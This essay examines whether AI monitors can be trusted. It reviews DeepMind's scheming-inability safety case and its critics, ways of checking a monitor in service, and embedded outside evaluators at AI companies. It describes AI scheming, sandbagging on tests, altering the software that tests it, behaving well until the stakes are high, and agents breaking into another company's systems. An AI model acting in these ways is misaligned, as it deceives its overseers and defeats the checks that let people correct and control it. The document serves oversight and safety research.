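Google DeepMind published an assurance case in 2025 that had to deal with this problem. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. The main claim is that a model used inside the company could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals. For the Gemini 2.5 Pro model, the argument runs as follows:

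1. To cause severe harm, a model with such goals would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its setting and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

Six outside reviewers examined this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). They organised their main objections into three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that a case has not justified its conclusion.

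The reviewers first objected that a model with some situational awareness could deliberately fail a test of it (sandbagging), which makes a low score ambiguous. DeepMind could not settle this by replying that Gemini shows no sign of harmful goals, because the claim is supposed to hold even if the model has them. The tests also overlap. Nine of the 11 awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, and the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They concluded that the results are moderate evidence that Gemini lacks the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

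In their counter-case on human oversight, Barrett and colleagues dispute the first step of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues reply that DeepMind never specifies who checks the AI's work, who can stop it or how quickly. AI systems also work faster than people and can produce more than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

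The reviewers also give examples of severe harm without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed erroneous orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample to the claim about ordinary supervision, but Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that supervision can fail but provide little evidence about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need.

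The third counter-case is that testing the product is not enough. Results for one version may not apply after an update, and a model used inside the company might be able to alter the software that tests it. The original case also does not show who could block a deployment under commercial pressure, or whether the testers are competent. Aviation regulators ask how engineers developed the software as well as how it performed.

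A separate assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), supports the concern about governance. It scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and gave seven of them zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. Its original paper had acknowledged several of the problems, including sandbagging, weaker oversight of AI than of people, and noisy results from the human comparison group. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

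The reviewers assessed whether the case could support a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. It is much stronger as a research paper, and they praise its clear structure and the release of its tests. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, also helped develop the review method and the dependability perspective described earlier, so the strict standard is unsurprising, but it is still the right one for anyone who plans to remove other safeguards.

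The argument that an AI system is unable to deceive its users is particularly weak for a monitor. Users want a monitor that understands its surroundings and notices subtle signs, and each improvement in those abilities weakens the argument further. They therefore need evidence about what the monitor does in deployment.

### Evidence to demand in service

Planted events are useful here only if the monitor cannot tell them from real ones, which is the hardest of the earlier requirements to meet. Real records are a good starting point. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before release, and that this made models less likely to recognise that they were being evaluated. A monitor's user could similarly insert old recordings of real fires into the live camera feed. To check for giveaways,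 engineers could train a separate program to tell planted events from real ones. If that program succeeds, the monitor may be able to do so too.

A second source of evidence is a sensor that the AI cannot influence. It should have its own wiring and keep its records where the AI cannot change them, and the AI should not see its readings before reporting. Suppose heat sensors in a company's 500 warehouses detect 20 fires over a few months, and the AI cameras miss five of them. If the cameras still missed only 1% of such fires, as they did in tests, the chance of missing five or more would be about one in 700,000. Sandbagging could explain the gap, but so could dirty lenses. In either case, the company should stop relying on the cameras and then look for the cause.

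People can also review a random sample of the cases the monitor passed as safe. Suppose an AI monitor correctly flags 900 harmful chatbot conversations in a month and passes a million others. Reviewers read a random 3,000 of the passed conversations and find nothing harmful. By the 3/*n* bound, up to one in 1,000 of the passed conversations could still be harmful. That would be 1,000 misses, so the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 900 ÷ 1,900, or 47%. If reviewers read 30,000 and found nothing harmful, the upper limit on misses would fall to 100 and the lower limit on sensitivity would rise to 90%.

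Reviewers can find ordinary errors faster by focusing on conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold. But a sandbagging monitor could give harmful conversations the lowest scores, so part of the sample has to be chosen without regard to score. Software outside the monitor's control should choose the sample after the monitor has reported. Reviewers need to read the original conversations, because a monitor that gave a harmful conversation a low score could also leave the harm out of its summary. Reviewers will also miss some harmful conversations, as people do when targets are rare, and the organisation can measure how often this happens by adding known harmful conversations to the sample.

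### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Most users cannot inspect how a supplier trained its model, but outside evaluators can if the supplier gives them access. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve a report on GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies and gave some of them more freedom to publish.

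Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced "employee-like access" for METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, has described its terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
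| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest others |
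| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

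Apollo's assessment comes closest to the question of cooperation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the four claims that it will test:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

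The third claim concerns behaviour in deployment, but it depends partly on the fourth, since an undetected attempt would not appear in the record. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

The other three assessors have different tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

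Critics replied that this is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he too spoke of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The criticism of the access is fair, because a company that chooses which employees an evaluator may meet can steer the evaluator away from a problem without hiding any documents.

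Both companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators that do not depend on it financially, yet Anthropic and Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). That makes Accenture's independence harder to judge. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation.

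Evaluators who have access may still be unable to make sense of what they see. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Evaluators who use AI to check AI need their own evidence that the checking model does its best.

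### Good behaviour until the stakes are high

A monitor could pass all of these checks for years and then fail to report the most important event. Planted events rarely carry real stakes, random reviews cover only what has already happened, and evaluators cannot try every situation. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that models then in use could suddenly "flip a switch" and start scheming in seriously harmful ways, but a model that behaved well until the crucial moment would provide no such evidence beforehand.

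A model that holds back only at a critical moment would have to recognise that moment. A few hundred realistic planted events will probably expose a monitor that holds back on at least 1% of events, but they would almost certainly miss one that holds back on one event in 100,000, or only when the stakes are visibly high.

No test can exclude this possibility, so it is better to consider what would happen if the monitor raised no alarm. Users can plan their backup for that case and make it as strong as the possible harm requires. If the warehouse owner keeps the heat-triggered sprinklers, good evidence of cooperation might justify fewer patrols, but it would not justify removing the sprinklers. A company that uses one AI model to screen another's actions may have no such simple backup, but it can still require a person to approve any irreversible action.
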